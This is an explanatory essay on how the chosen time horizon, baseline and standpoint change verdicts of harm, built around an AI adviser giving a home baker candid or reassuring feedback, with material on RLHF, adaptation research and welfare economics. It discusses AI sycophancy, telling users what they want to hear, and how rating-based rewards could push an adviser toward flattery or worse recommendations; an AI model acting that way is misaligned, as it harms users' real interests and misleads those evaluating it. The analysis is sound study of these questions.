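# Immediate Distress or Long-Run Outcome: Choosing the Time Horizon for Judging Harm from AI Actions

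## What is an evaluation horizon, and how can it reverse a verdict of harm?

An evaluation horizon is the period after an action whose effects count when someone judges the action. The choice of horizon can reverse the verdict because an action's effects may be bad at first and good later, or the other way around. Having a tooth pulled hurts that day but brings years of benefit, while a payday loan helps at first and becomes expensive within months. Doctors, economists and judges have long had to choose horizons. The same choice now applies to AI systems because people ask them for advice whose consequences come well after the conversation ends. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" more than the company had seen even a year earlier.

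Suppose a woman who bakes cakes at home wants to leave her job to do it full time. She shows her accounts to an AI adviser and asks whether the plan is sound. It isn't, because her prices don't cover the time she puts in. The adviser can tell her this, or it can reassure her and not mention the prices.

Suppose she takes the candid answer badly. Her first week is miserable, the second less so, and by the third she is as well off as she would have been without the answer. From the fourth week on, her higher prices make each week slightly better than it would have been. The reassuring answer gives her two pleasant weeks, but after that she is slightly worse off every week because she now accepts underpriced orders without hesitation.

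### Scoring the two answers

How well her life goes at each moment after the answer is her welfare path. The baseline is the welfare path she would have had without it: here, she never asks, stays in two minds and takes few orders. Write $w_t$ for her actual welfare in week $t$ and $b_t$ for her baseline welfare in that week. The cumulative harm up to week $T$ is then

$$H(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}(b_t-w_t).$$

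$H$ is positive for a harm and negative for a benefit. The cumulative score is $-H$, so gains are positive. The endpoint score is $w_T-b_T$, the gain or loss in the last week alone. Both scores are shown below in weekly points relative to the baseline.

| Week | Candid, that week | Candid, total | Reassuring, that week | Reassuring, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | −6 | +2 | +2 |
| 2 | −3 | −9 | +1 | +3 |
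| 3 | 0 | −9 | 0 | +3 |
| 4 | +1 | −8 | −0.5 | +2.5 |
| 9 | +1 | −3 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 11 | +1 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 12 | +1 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 26 | +1 | +14 | −0.5 | −8.5 |

On endpoint scores, the reassuring answer leads for the first two weeks, the answers tie in week 3, and the candid answer leads from week 4 onwards. On cumulative scores, the answers tie at −1 in week 11, and the candid answer leads only after that. At week 6, the candid answer therefore ranks higher on endpoint scores and the reassuring answer ranks higher on cumulative scores, even though the data are the same.

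The verdicts of harm change on different dates from the ranking. Reassurance is a net benefit through week 8 and a net harm from week 10. Candour is a net harm through week 11 and a net benefit from week 13. Judged at week 10 or 11, both answers count as harmful, and she would have been better off not asking.

These numbers are assumptions, and the evidence for paths of this shape is mixed. The early appeal of reassurance is better supported than the later harm. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the replies of a sycophantic AI (one that tells users what they want to hear) 9% higher in quality than those of a non-sycophantic one. Given the choice, most participants in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) picked the sycophantic AI because the conversation was easy and they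 felt understood, rather than for the quality of its advice. The later harm is less certain because *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested a measurably sycophantic model and found that its advice still made people more accurate on average on questions with a correct answer. The candid path also assumes that she recovers within three weeks, but how fast people adapt to bad news is an empirical question.

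Instead of stopping the clock at some week, an evaluator can let later weeks count for less. A discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies each later week's welfare once more:

$$H_\gamma=\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,t-1}(b_t-w_t).$$

For any weekly factor $\gamma$ below 1, the sum here stays finite even over an unlimited future, because a steady gain of one point from week 4 onwards adds up to $\gamma^3/(1-\gamma)$. The candid answer then scores $-6-3\gamma+\gamma^3/(1-\gamma)$ and the reassuring one $2+\gamma-0.5\gamma^3/(1-\gamma)$. At a factor of 0.9, these scores are about −1.4 and −0.7, so both answers harm her and reassurance harms her less. At 0.95, they are about +8.3 and −5.6. The candid answer scores higher once the factor exceeds roughly 0.904.

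The difference between weekly discount factors of 0.9 and 0.95 compounds over time. A week that lies a year further off keeps about 7% of its weight at 0.95 and 0.4% at 0.9. The weights add up to 20 full weeks at 0.95 and 10 at 0.9, so a discount factor works as a horizon with a gradual cutoff.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) use a sum of this kind to define the utility an AI adviser's user ends up with. The sum starts when the conversation ends and runs long enough for the user to experience the outcomes. It has no baseline, but it can still rank two answers, because subtracting the same baseline from both wouldn't change their order. A claim that one of the answers harmed the user would require a baseline.

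### Four choices inside one verdict

The claim "the candid answer harmed her" depends on four decisions that people often treat as one: how long to look, how much weight to give each moment, what to compare the outcome with, and whose standpoint to use. Changing any one of them can change the verdict, even if the other three stay the same.

The STICH heart surgery trial shows how a longer follow-up can change a verdict. It assigned 1,212 patients with failing hearts and diseased coronary arteries to bypass surgery or to treatment with medicines. Its first report, at about five years, found no significant difference on the main outcome. According to the review *Role of Coronary Revascularization in Patients with Ischemic Heart Disease*, cardiovascular deaths were higher in the surgery group early in the follow-up. *Understanding the role of coronary artery revascularization* reports that after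 a median of 9.8 years, 40.5% of the surgery group had died of cardiovascular causes, against 49.3% of the other group, and 58.9% against 66.1% had died of any cause. The patients, the alternative treatment and the outcome were the same throughout, and the change in results didn't depend on anyone's values.

Choosing a whole life as the horizon does not settle how to weight its periods. In *Well-Being and Time*, the philosopher David Velleman imagines two lives with equal sums of momentary well-being. One improves from a deprived childhood to a contented old age, and the other declines from a blissful childhood to a miserable end. Velleman thinks most people would call the improving life better. A defender of simple addition can reply that people imagine the joys and miseries of later life as more intense, which would break the assumption that the sums are equal. Velleman doubts this, because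 people asked for a reason would more likely say that a life that gets better is preferable to one that gets worse.

An endpoint score would also favour the climbing life, but because of when its good years fall, which Velleman rejects as a reason. A politician offered ten good years in either his thirties or his fifties, and told nothing else, would probably not care much which he got. On Velleman's view, people value the way later success can redeem earlier struggle, as when a troubled marriage matures instead of ending in divorce. If he is right, no set of weights fixed by date alone can give the value of a life, and both of the scores above are approximations.

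*A Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh, 2022) illustrates the choice of comparison with a doctor whose drug slows a dying patient's decline. The patient is worse off than before she took the drug but better off than she would have been without it. Unruh keeps the comparison with her earlier state as part of an account of what it is to suffer harm, but denies that it shows that the doctor harmed anyone.

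The baseline defined above uses the second comparison. *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit* (Carlson, 2018) calls this probably the most widely held account of harm, on which an act harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. An act that isn't harmful overall can still do partial harm, as when someone breaks your leg while saving your life. The baker's two bad weeks are a partial harm however long the horizon, even if a later gain outweighs them.

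The phrase "without it" is harder to define than it looks. If the baker's sister would have told her the same thing that evening, the adviser's candour did not change her path and, on this account, did her neither harm nor good. Carlson gives a harsher example, in which a punch that breaks your nose counts as a benefit because a baseball bat would otherwise have hit you.

Some computer scientists handle the problem by defining harm relative to an explicit default. The definition in *Counterfactual harm* (2022) requires a default action, which need not be doing nothing. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) uses a default level of welfare instead. In its example, Batman keeps a set of golf clubs he would otherwise have given to Robin. Ordinarily, Batman has only failed to benefit Robin. But if Robin has caddied for him for years and received new clubs every season, getting the clubs becomes the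 default, so Batman harms Robin by keeping them.

Another of Carlson's cases shows why both of the adviser's answers need the same baseline. A darts player wins $1,000 for hitting one board and $100 for hitting another. Had she missed the first board, she would have hit a thin ring around it worth $1,200; had she missed the second, she would have won nothing. If we compare each hit with what would have happened without it, the $1,000 hit harms her and the $100 hit benefits her, but that gives her no reason to aim for the $100 board. If we measure both hits against the same baseline, the $1,000 hit ranks higher. Someone still has to justify the choice of baseline, and Carlson tentatively doubts that tying harm to a named alternative solves much.

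Even after fixing the years, the weights and the alternative, an evaluator can reach different verdicts depending on the standpoint, meaning which of a person's past or future selves supplies the values. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Pettigrew considers someone deciding whether to adopt a child. He may value remaining child-free beforehand but come to value other things as a parent. Pettigrew proposes treating the person as a collective of selves with different values and deciding on behalf of all of them. The baker's values could change too. Suppose the candid answer leads her to give up on the business, and a year later she no longer wants one. She lost something by her old values but not by her new ones. Whether that change cancels the harm or only hides it is a moral question, which a scoring rule can't settle.

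### Who judges, and when

Human judgements of this sort also shape how an AI adviser answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers start with a language model that can already write and follow instructions. They collect pairs of answers to the same prompts, along with people's judgements of which answer in each pair is better. They use those judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers roughly as the judges would. Then they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern around the time of ChatGPT's launch, used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final stage. By 2026, the leading models go through many more rounds and several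 other kinds of training.

Standard reinforcement learning maximises a discounted sum of rewards over many steps, much like the discounted score above. Lambert explains that RLHF usually has only one step, in which the model receives a prompt, gives a complete answer and gets a single reward for the whole answer. Implementations typically set the discount factor to 1, so every word of the answer shares equally in that reward. The baker's fourth week affects the reward only if whoever judged the answer was thinking about it.

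The optimisation horizon is the span of future reward that training maximises, and it can differ from the evaluation horizon. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) deliberately separate the two in *MONA*. Their method trains an agent only on the reward for its next step, equivalent to a discount factor of zero. But the overseer who sets that reward includes an estimate of how useful the step will be later, so the evaluation horizon is longer.

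That overseer judges in advance, and so does the agent when it chooses an answer. An overseer can also wait for the outcome. Liang and colleagues use "foresight feedback" for a rating that depends on predicting the outcome, and "hindsight feedback" for one given after the outcome has been seen or simulated. They point out that, in foresight feedback, the answer may already have influenced the prediction. For example, a baker who has just heard that her plan is sound expects good weeks and therefore rates the adviser highly.

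Judging in hindsight removes that influence but lets luck affect the verdict. Moral philosophers have long disputed whether the rightness of an act depends on its actual consequences or on its foreseen, foreseeable or likely ones, a contrast drawn in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Reducing Suffering's *Instrumental Judgment and Expectational Consequentialism* gives a simple example. One medical procedure always causes ten minutes of pain, while another has a 90% chance of causing none and a 10% chance of causing twenty minutes. The second procedure's expected pain is two minutes, so it is the right choice even when it ends up causing twenty.

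The adviser faces the same kind of gamble. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the baker acts on the candid answer and gains 14 points by week 26, and a 20% chance that she is hurt, ignores the answer and ends at −9. The expected score for the candid answer is +9.4, compared with −8.5 for reassurance. But in the second case, an overseer who looks only at the outcome will see that she ended at −9 and conclude that the adviser should have reassured her.

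## How far do people adapt to losses, and how fast?

Adaptation happens when a person's feelings or life satisfaction move back towards their earlier level after a lasting change. How far people adapt depends on the loss. In surveys that follow the same people for years, widows and widowers regain most of their earlier life satisfaction. People who become disabled regain perhaps a third to a half of what they lost, though one analysis found almost no recovery. Men who stay unemployed regain very little. Nearly all of this evidence comes from yearly questionnaires, so it can't show whether the baker would get over a discouraging answer in three weeks, but it does indicate which harms a late measurement is likely to miss.

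### Why the lottery winners can't settle it

For decades, most psychologists who studied happiness expected adaptation to be quick and complete. Luhmann and Intelisano (2018), in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, trace much of this expectation to Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell, who proposed in 1971 that people judge each new experience against an average of their past ones. A pay rise, for example, feels good only until it becomes part of that average. Brickman and Campbell called this a hedonic treadmill and inferred that no policy could make a population happier for long.

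The most famous evidence is a 1978 study in which Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman compared 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents and 22 controls. The accident victims were significantly less happy than the controls. The winners were somewhat happier, but with so few people the difference could have been chance. Oswald and Powdthavee (2007) point out in *Does Happiness Adapt?* that the study supports neither of the claims it is often cited for, that winners are no happier than anyone else and that paralysed people are as happy as the able-bodied.

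The main problem, which a larger sample wouldn't have fixed, is that the researchers questioned each group only once, after the event, so they had no earlier measurements to compare with. Clark, Diener and colleagues explain in *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* how this can mislead. Outgoing people may be more likely to take up the activities that cause spinal injuries, and they may also have been happier than average to begin with. A group of paralysed people could then look almost as happy as everyone else even though each was much less happy than before the injury.

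### Disability: partial recovery, and a dispute about method

Panel studies survey the same people year after year, and some of them become disabled, widowed or unemployed during the study. Oswald and Powdthavee used a British panel whose members rate their life satisfaction from 1 to 7. They counted people as disabled only if their condition kept them from working. They had at least five consecutive years of answers from 61 people who became disabled. Average satisfaction was about 4.8 in each of the two years before the disability, 3.7 in the year it began and 4.1 two years later, so they had regained a little over a third of the drop. In a smaller group disabled by accidents, satisfaction fell by nearly two points and had recovered slightly more than half of that after two years.

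Because these groups were small, the main estimates come from a regression on the whole panel, which compares the effect of a new disability with the effect of one that has already lasted three years. Moderately disabled people, who could still dress themselves, climb stairs and do housework, were at first about 0.41 points below their usual level and after three years about 0.20 below it, a recovery of roughly 50%. Severely disabled people, who could not do at least one of those things, went from 0.60 below to 0.41 below, a recovery of a little over 30%. When Oswald and Powdthavee kept only people who had answered in every year, they estimated greater recovery. It was above 60% for severe disability, and they could not rule out complete recovery from moderate disability.

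The psychologist Richard Lucas analysed the same British survey and a German one and found hardly any adaptation to disability. One survey followed 679 people who became disabled, for an average of about seven years before onset and seven years after, and the other followed 272 for shorter periods. Their happiness fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, depending on the analysis.

Oswald and Powdthavee think the statistical method explains most of the disagreement. They used fixed effects, which compare each person only with herself in other years. Lucas's method was closer to random effects, which also use differences between people. If people with long-lasting disabilities were less satisfied before they became disabled, a comparison between people can make that difference look like a failure to recover. When Oswald and Powdthavee ran random-effects models on their own data,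 the recovery disappeared. The deficit in satisfaction after three years was about 0.8 points for moderate disability and 1.1 for severe, slightly larger than at the start.

Fixed effects suit the question better, since adaptation is a change within one person. But Lucas followed people for longer, and Oswald and Powdthavee say they could not resolve all the differences. They also considered whether disabled people come to use the rating scale differently. A separate measure of psychiatric distress in the same survey also showed a rebound, which makes it less likely that the recovery only reflects a change in how people use the scale.

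### Unemployment, widowhood and divorce

Clark and colleagues studied six events using more than 130,000 yearly answers from West Germans, who rated their satisfaction from 0 to 10 between 1984 and 2003. For each event, the researchers used the same method to estimate how far people were from their own usual level in the first year, the second year and so on.

Men were 0.76 points below their usual level in their first year of unemployment and 0.85 below it in their fifth. Women were 0.53 below in their first year. After four years the effect for women was no longer statistically clear, but those later estimates rested on about thirty answers per period. These figures cover only people who stayed unemployed. Being laid off had a much smaller effect, 0.25 points for men and 0.14 for women in the first year, which was gone by the third year. The layoff estimates control for whether the person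 is currently working, which suggests that people get over the dismissal itself and that the lasting damage comes from being without work.

The death of a spouse caused the largest immediate drop of the six events, about 1.02 points for both sexes. In the second year, widowers were 0.21 points below their usual level and widows were 0.32 points below theirs. After five years, both were about 0.3 points above it.

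Which loss is worse for a man therefore depends on the time horizon. In the first year, widowhood is worse, at 1.02 points against 0.76 for unemployment. If we add up the yearly estimates, unemployment is worse after two years, at 1.54 points against 1.23, and more than twice as bad after five, at 3.64 against 1.50. The sums are rough, because the sample had only 123 new widowers and the unemployment figures leave out everyone who found a job.

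Divorce differs because most of the unhappiness comes before it. Men were lowest in the year before the divorce, at 0.49 points below their usual level. Women were lowest a year earlier, at 0.23 points below. In the first year after the divorce, neither sex was clearly below its usual level, and five or more years later both were above it.

This comparison makes adaptation to divorce look more complete than it is. The equation has no separate terms for the years before the divorce, so the last bad years of the marriage lower the "usual level". Estimates of adaptation to widowhood have the same problem, since Infurna, Wiest and colleagues (2017) found that life satisfaction starts to decline about two and a half years before a spouse dies. The usual level also differs from the baseline that defines harm. Someone who leaves a marriage that was getting worse may be better off for it even if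 she never regains her earlier satisfaction.

Other analyses of widowhood find a slower recovery. The review in *Resilience, Life Events, and Well-Being During Midlife* says recovery takes about seven years, based on work by Lucas and colleagues, and may remain incomplete. *Population- and Individual-Level Changes in Life Satisfaction Surrounding Major Life Stressors*, which also uses German data, found that average life satisfaction recovered only partly after divorce, spousal loss and unemployment. In contrast, *Dramatic effects but fast adaptation* (Asselmann and Specht, 2023), a study of 989 people who had lost a partner and 276 who had lost a child, found that these losses had dramatic effects but people adapted quickly.

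Life events also come in clusters, which makes their separate effects hard to measure. A separation may lead to a house move and then a new partner, and if a model includes only one of these events, its estimate for that event can include the effects of the others. In *Life Events and Life Satisfaction*, Krämer, Rohrer and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters using 41,402 events in the lives of 40,121 Germans. They found that the choice of model made little difference for bereavement and employment, but made small, consistent differences for relationships and childbirth. Clustering therefore gives little reason to doubt the older estimates for unemployment and widowhood, but those for separation need more care.

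| Loss | First drop in life satisfaction | Speed of recovery | How complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layoff | 0.25 (men), 0.14 (women), on a 0–10 scale | One to two years | Full, according to Clark and colleagues |
| Divorce | Mostly before the divorce: up to 0.49 (men), 0.23 (women), on a 0–10 scale | By the first year after | Full according to Clark and colleagues; partial in *Population- and Individual-Level Changes* |
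| Death of a spouse | About 1.0 on a 0–10 scale | Mostly within two years, or about seven | Full according to Clark and colleagues; possibly incomplete in *Resilience, Life Events, and Well-Being* |
| Moderate disability | About 0.4 on a 1–7 scale | Over three years | About 50% according to Oswald and Powdthavee; little according to Lucas |
| Severe disability | About 0.6 on a 1–7 scale | Over three years | A little over 30% according to Oswald and Powdthavee; little according to Lucas |
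| Continuing unemployment | 0.76 (men), 0.53 (women), on a 0–10 scale | No clear recovery in the first four years | Little for men, some for women, according to Clark and colleagues |

These are all averages, and individuals vary widely around them. *Population- and Individual-Level Changes* found a continuous spread of responses, with no sign of separate types such as "resilient" and "vulnerable" people. An adviser can therefore predict little about how one client will fare from the average path. Repeated losses may also make recovery harder. In *Repeated Bereavement Takes Its Toll on Subjective Well-Being*, people's life satisfaction recovered on average after the earlier deaths in their social circle but not after the sixth.

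### Feelings and life satisfaction can part ways

Most of these figures come from asking people to judge their life as a whole, and that judgement need not match how they feel on an ordinary afternoon. Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues (2012), in *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events*, combined 188 publications covering 65,911 people and eight events, including marriage, bereavement and retirement. For most events, the effects on life satisfaction were stronger and more consistent than those on feelings. Whether people generally regard an event as desirable did not explain the differences between events.

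*Job displacement and subjective well-being* uses an American survey of how people spend their days to study job loss. Men who had lost a job one to two years earlier rated their lives about 0.56 points lower on a ladder from worst to best possible life. Their reported happiness during the day was not measurably lower, and they were, if anything, slightly less stressed. Women who had lost a job in the previous two years reported more pain, sadness and stress than other women, and the gap was smaller among those whose job loss was less recent.

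Feelings and satisfaction with life also differ in how they adapt to gains. UTS (2020) describes an Australian study that followed 14,000 people from 2002 to 2016 and covered 18 kinds of life event. People's feelings returned to normal within two years of every kind of good event, but retirement and financial windfalls continued to raise their satisfaction with life.

An evaluator who tracks people's moods will often find a smaller effect than one who asks about their lives as a whole. In an extreme case mentioned by Oswald and Powdthavee, a study sampled the moods of kidney patients on dialysis from moment to moment and found little sign that they were less happy than healthy people. An evaluator who relied on that measure alone might conclude that kidney failure does hardly any harm.

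### Predicting one's own recovery

Before a decision, the person affected has to guess how quickly they will adapt. Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and colleagues argued in *Immune Neglect* (1998) that people tend to expect to adapt more slowly than they do. In one of their studies, assistant professors expected that being denied tenure would leave them much less happy for several years, but former assistant professors who had been denied it in the previous few years were not significantly less happy than those who had received it. Gilbert and Wilson's explanation is that people overlook how good they are at explaining away a disappointment. Later work added a second cause: people focus on the event and forget everything else that will fill their days.

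Researchers disagree about how large these errors are. Linda Levine and colleagues argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012) that much of the apparent error comes from how the questions are worded. Someone asked to predict her feelings after an election may describe how she will feel about the result. If researchers later ask how she feels in general, her answer will be milder even if her prediction was right. When Levine and colleagues asked about feelings towards the event both times, forecasts were considerably more accurate. Wilson and Gilbert replied in 2013 that the error also appears in studies whose questions don't allow this misreading.

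For judging harm, how a person feels in general matters more than how she feels when she thinks about the loss. She can correctly predict how much a refusal will hurt whenever she thinks of it and still overestimate how much it will hurt overall, because she won't think of it all the time.

People who have just suffered a loss can be too hopeful about how they will adapt. Peeters, Smith and colleagues (2012) asked patients with new disabilities to predict how they would be doing later. The patients expected clear improvement but reported little. Predictions can therefore be wrong in either direction, since people who only imagine having a disability can be too gloomy about it.

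### When a permanent loss looks milder than a temporary one

Hope can slow adaptation. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed patients who had just had a colostomy or a similar operation, after which waste leaves the body through an opening in the abdomen and collects in a bag. The operation was potentially reversible for 41 patients and permanent for the other 30. The patients answered questionnaires one week, one month and six months after leaving hospital.

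| Measure | Patients | One week | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction (1–7) | Reversible | 4.44 | 3.95 |
| Life satisfaction (1–7) | Permanent | 4.06 | 4.52 |
| Quality of life (0–10) | Reversible | 5.80 | 5.29 |
| Quality of life (0–10) | Permanent | 5.57 | 6.89 |

The permanent group improved significantly on both measures. The decline in the reversible group was not statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude that those patients failed to adapt than that they got worse. The two groups had similar trouble with symptoms such as leaking bags. Among other explanations for the difference, Smith and colleagues suggest that people may put off the pain of accepting a loss while they might still escape it, and that the prospect of a normal body may make the present one harder to live with.

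The study has weaknesses. The researchers could not assign patients at random, and cancer was more common in the permanent group, although they adjusted for the cause of the operation. Only 33 patients gave usable answers at both one week and six months, but an analysis of those 33 alone showed the same pattern. The researchers did not measure mood from moment to moment, and they note that the reversible group might have improved on that measure.

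The study's most important limitation for choosing a horizon is that the researchers excluded patients' later scores once their operations had been reversed. By the six-month survey, this had happened to 13 patients in the reversible group, almost as many as the 14 who remained in the final comparison. For the reversible group, that comparison therefore measures only what it is like to keep waiting for a reversal.

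Judged by these scores alone, the reversible operation looks slightly better at one week, by 0.23 points on the ten-point scale, but the permanent one looks better at six months, by 1.6 points. Yet Smith and colleagues observe that almost nobody would choose a permanent disability over a temporary one, and they don't suggest that surgeons recommend permanent operations. A score taken late can make an irreversible harm look milder than a reversible one because people stop struggling against what they can't change. An AI adviser rewarded only for patients' ratings at six months would have a reason to favour the permanent operation.

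A longer horizon might correct the ranking by including life after the reversal, but only if the evaluator keeps counting the patients who have recovered. If patients in the permanent group went on rating their lives highly, a longer horizon would not show what they had lost. To measure that loss, the evaluator would also have to record what each patient's body could still do.

Smith and colleagues draw a different lesson, about how to deliver bad news. Doctors find hopeful news easier to give and tend to assume it is kinder. If hope delays adaptation, a hopeful prognosis for a patient who won't recover may spare the doctor an awkward conversation but leave the patient worse off for months. An AI adviser could likewise leave the baker worse off by telling her that her plan might still work when her accounts show it won't.

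## Which moments count in welfare economics?

Economists have two concepts of welfare that can conflict. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, and experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels. Almost nobody would choose a permanent colostomy over a reversible one, yet the patients with permanent ones were more satisfied at six months. For most of the twentieth century, economists worked only with decision utility. They argued that nobody can observe feelings, and that rational people who want to feel good will choose accordingly anyway.

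Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, rejected both arguments. They imagine a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. He has forgotten the shock by the next morning, so he is indifferent between the toasters. The toasters have equal decision utility but different experienced utility, so an evaluator who looked only at his choices would miss the harm.

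### Adding up the moments

Kahneman and colleagues start from instant utility, which is how pleasant or unpleasant a moment is when the person lives through it. They then set out three conditions for combining moments into a total:

1. Adding a neutral stretch, neither pleasant nor unpleasant, leaves the total unchanged.
2. Making any moment better never lowers the total.
3. Replacing one part of an episode with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole, whatever comes before or after.

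Under some technical assumptions, they prove that these conditions hold exactly when the total ranks episodes by

$$U=\int_0^T v(u(t))\,dt.$$

Here $u(t)$ is instant utility at time $t$, and $v$ converts ratings into amounts that an evaluator can add, with a neutral moment counting as zero. This is necessary because a pain rated 8 may not be twice as bad as one rated 4. If equal steps on the scale already mean equal differences in feeling, the evaluator can add the ratings directly.

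In this total, an hour of a given feeling counts the same whenever it occurs, and two hours count twice as much as one. The baker's cumulative score works the same way, with a week at her baseline as the neutral week. The first condition alone rules out the alternatives, because adding a neutral week at the end changes her endpoint score to zero, and adding one at the beginning means that a discount factor reduces the weight of every later week.

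Counting the full duration of an experience can also overturn a favourable impression of it. An hour of pleasure followed by ten hours of mild discomfort is good overall only if the pleasure is, on average, more than ten times as intense as the discomfort. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that addicts who don't regret their addiction give too little weight to how long the bad periods last.

The third condition is the most disputable, because it makes the value of one period independent of the others. Kahneman and colleagues accept that a strenuous walk feels different after a morning of tennis, but reply that the walker's ratings will already reflect this. This reply accounts for tiredness but doesn't answer Velleman, who thinks later success can redeem an earlier struggle whether or not the success feels any better as a result. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*,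 also finds philosophical problems with this condition and with treating all dates alike. Kahneman and colleagues limit their claim to cases where someone has separately judged that feelings are a relevant measure.

### When a longer procedure leaves a better memory

People seldom record their feelings as they go, so an evaluator usually has to ask them afterwards. Their answers give remembered utility, which can differ from the total of what they felt from moment to moment. For short episodes, Kahneman and colleagues found that the average of how people felt at the most intense moment and at the end predicts the memory well, a pattern called the peak-end rule. Duration has little or no separate effect.

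In one of their experiments, 32 people held a hand in painfully cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The long trial began with the same 60 seconds and continued for another 30 while the water warmed to 15°C. The long trial therefore contained all the pain of the short one and more, but 69% chose to repeat the long one. For most participants, average pain fell from 8.5 to 4.4 on a 14-point scale during the extra 30 seconds. If 8.5 was also the peak, the peak-end average is 8.5 for the short trial and about 6.5 for the long one.

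*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) tested the same idea in a hospital. The study randomly assigned 682 patients to a normal colonoscopy or to one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This was uncomfortable, but usually less painful than what came before. Patients rated their pain every minute and didn't know which version they were having. Staff learned the assignment only in the final stage, so it couldn't affect how they carried out the earlier part of the examination.

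| Measure | Normal | Extended |
|---|---|---|
| Duration (minutes) | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Average pain (0–10) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Pain in the last three minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Total discomfort, as remembered (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Rank among eight unpleasant experiences (8 = worst) | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The differences in final pain and in both measures of memory were statistically significant, but the differences in duration and average pain were not, so the trial doesn't show that the extended group suffered more in total. The cold-water experiment is better evidence for that part of the claim, because each person went through both versions. The trial adds evidence that a gentler ending improves the memory of a real medical procedure.

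The effect on behaviour is less certain. The raw difference in return rates over a median of 5.3 years could have been due to chance. After adjusting for earlier colonoscopies, the reason for the examination and any abnormal findings, Redelmeier and colleagues estimated that the extension raised the odds of returning by 41% (confidence interval 2% to 96%). The effect appeared mainly in patients who were otherwise unlikely to come back, of whom 43% returned after the extended procedure and 32% after the normal one.

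An evaluator who adds up a patient's moments will count the extra minutes as a small harm, while one who asks the patient later will probably find a benefit. The total is the better measure of the procedure itself. People seem to agree when the choice is clear. Kahneman and colleagues report that people who directly compared a short and a long hypothetical episode almost always chose the one with less pain.

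But a memory also has effects, and a long enough evaluation horizon will include them. Dreading the next examination is unpleasant. If a better memory brings a patient back and the doctor finds a cancer early, the benefit could far outweigh a few uncomfortable minutes. An evaluator can therefore approve of extending the examination without treating memory as the measure of welfare. The same distinction applies to the rating a user gives at the end of a conversation with an AI adviser, because that rating is also a judgement from memory. A warm ending might raise it without improving the advice.

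### Which self should set the standard?

Choices can also conflict with one another, depending on how far ahead people make them. Many people plan to start an unpleasant task next week and put it off again when next week comes. Economists call this present bias and usually describe it with the beta-delta formula, in which a person at time $t$ values the present and future as

$$U_t=u_t+\beta\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\delta^k u_{t+k}.$$

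Here $\delta$ is an ordinary discount factor, and $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of everything after the present by the same proportion. When $\beta$ is 1, the passage of time alone never changes how someone ranks two plans. When $\beta$ is lower, the ranking can reverse when a cost or pleasure becomes immediate.

Suppose the baker counts the first 14 weeks after an answer, with $\delta=1$ and $\beta=0.7$. In the figures used earlier, she loses 6 points from the candid answer in the first week and gains 8 over the other thirteen. On the day of the answer, she values it at $-6+0.7\times 8=-0.4$. A week earlier, both the loss and the gain are still in the future, so she values it at $0.7\times(-6+8)=1.4$.

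| Option | A week ahead | On the day | With $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | +1.4 | −0.4 | +2 |
| Reassuring answer | −1.75 | −1.15 | −2.5 |
| Not asking | 0 | 0 | 0 |

So she plans to ask for a candid opinion next Monday, but on Monday she decides not to. If she doesn't foresee changing her mind, she may make the same plan every week.

Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin argued in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999) that we should judge welfare by a person's long-run preferences, with $\beta$ set to 1. They imagine the person at an earlier date, when she has nothing to decide yet and no reason to favour one period over another. By this standard, the baker loses 2 points by not asking. Her miserable first week still counts in full, but it gets no extra weight for being about to happen.

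Their example shows how large the loss can become. A student must write a report on one of four Saturdays and miss that week's film. The films get better each week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13. With $\beta=0.5$, a student who doesn't expect to delay again always prefers to wait, because half the value of next week's film is less than the full value of this week's. He ends up missing the best film, worth 13, instead of the first, worth 3. A student with the same bias who knows he will procrastinate writes the report on the second Saturday, missing a film worth 5, because he foresees that he would otherwise leave it until the last Saturday.

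In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel declined to give any one self this authority. The self who faces the burden today also has preferences, and calling them a mistake requires an argument. Under their rule, one option is better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the circumstances. The rule therefore can't rank asking against not asking for the baker, because she prefers one a week ahead and the other on the day. It can still rank candour above reassurance, because she would choose candour on both dates if she could decide how the adviser will reply.

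Bernheim and Rangel also allow an evaluator to disregard some choices, such as those made when a person's brain is processing information badly. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, give the example of an alcoholic who wants to lose all future access to drink just after satisfying a craving, but wants a drink again when the craving returns. An evaluator might disregard the second preference if craving had distorted the alcoholic's thinking. Loewenstein and Ubel doubt that anyone can yet tell such a distortion from a strong desire by examining the brain. They suspect that evaluators favor the preference he has when calmer because the evaluators think following it will leave him better off in the long term.

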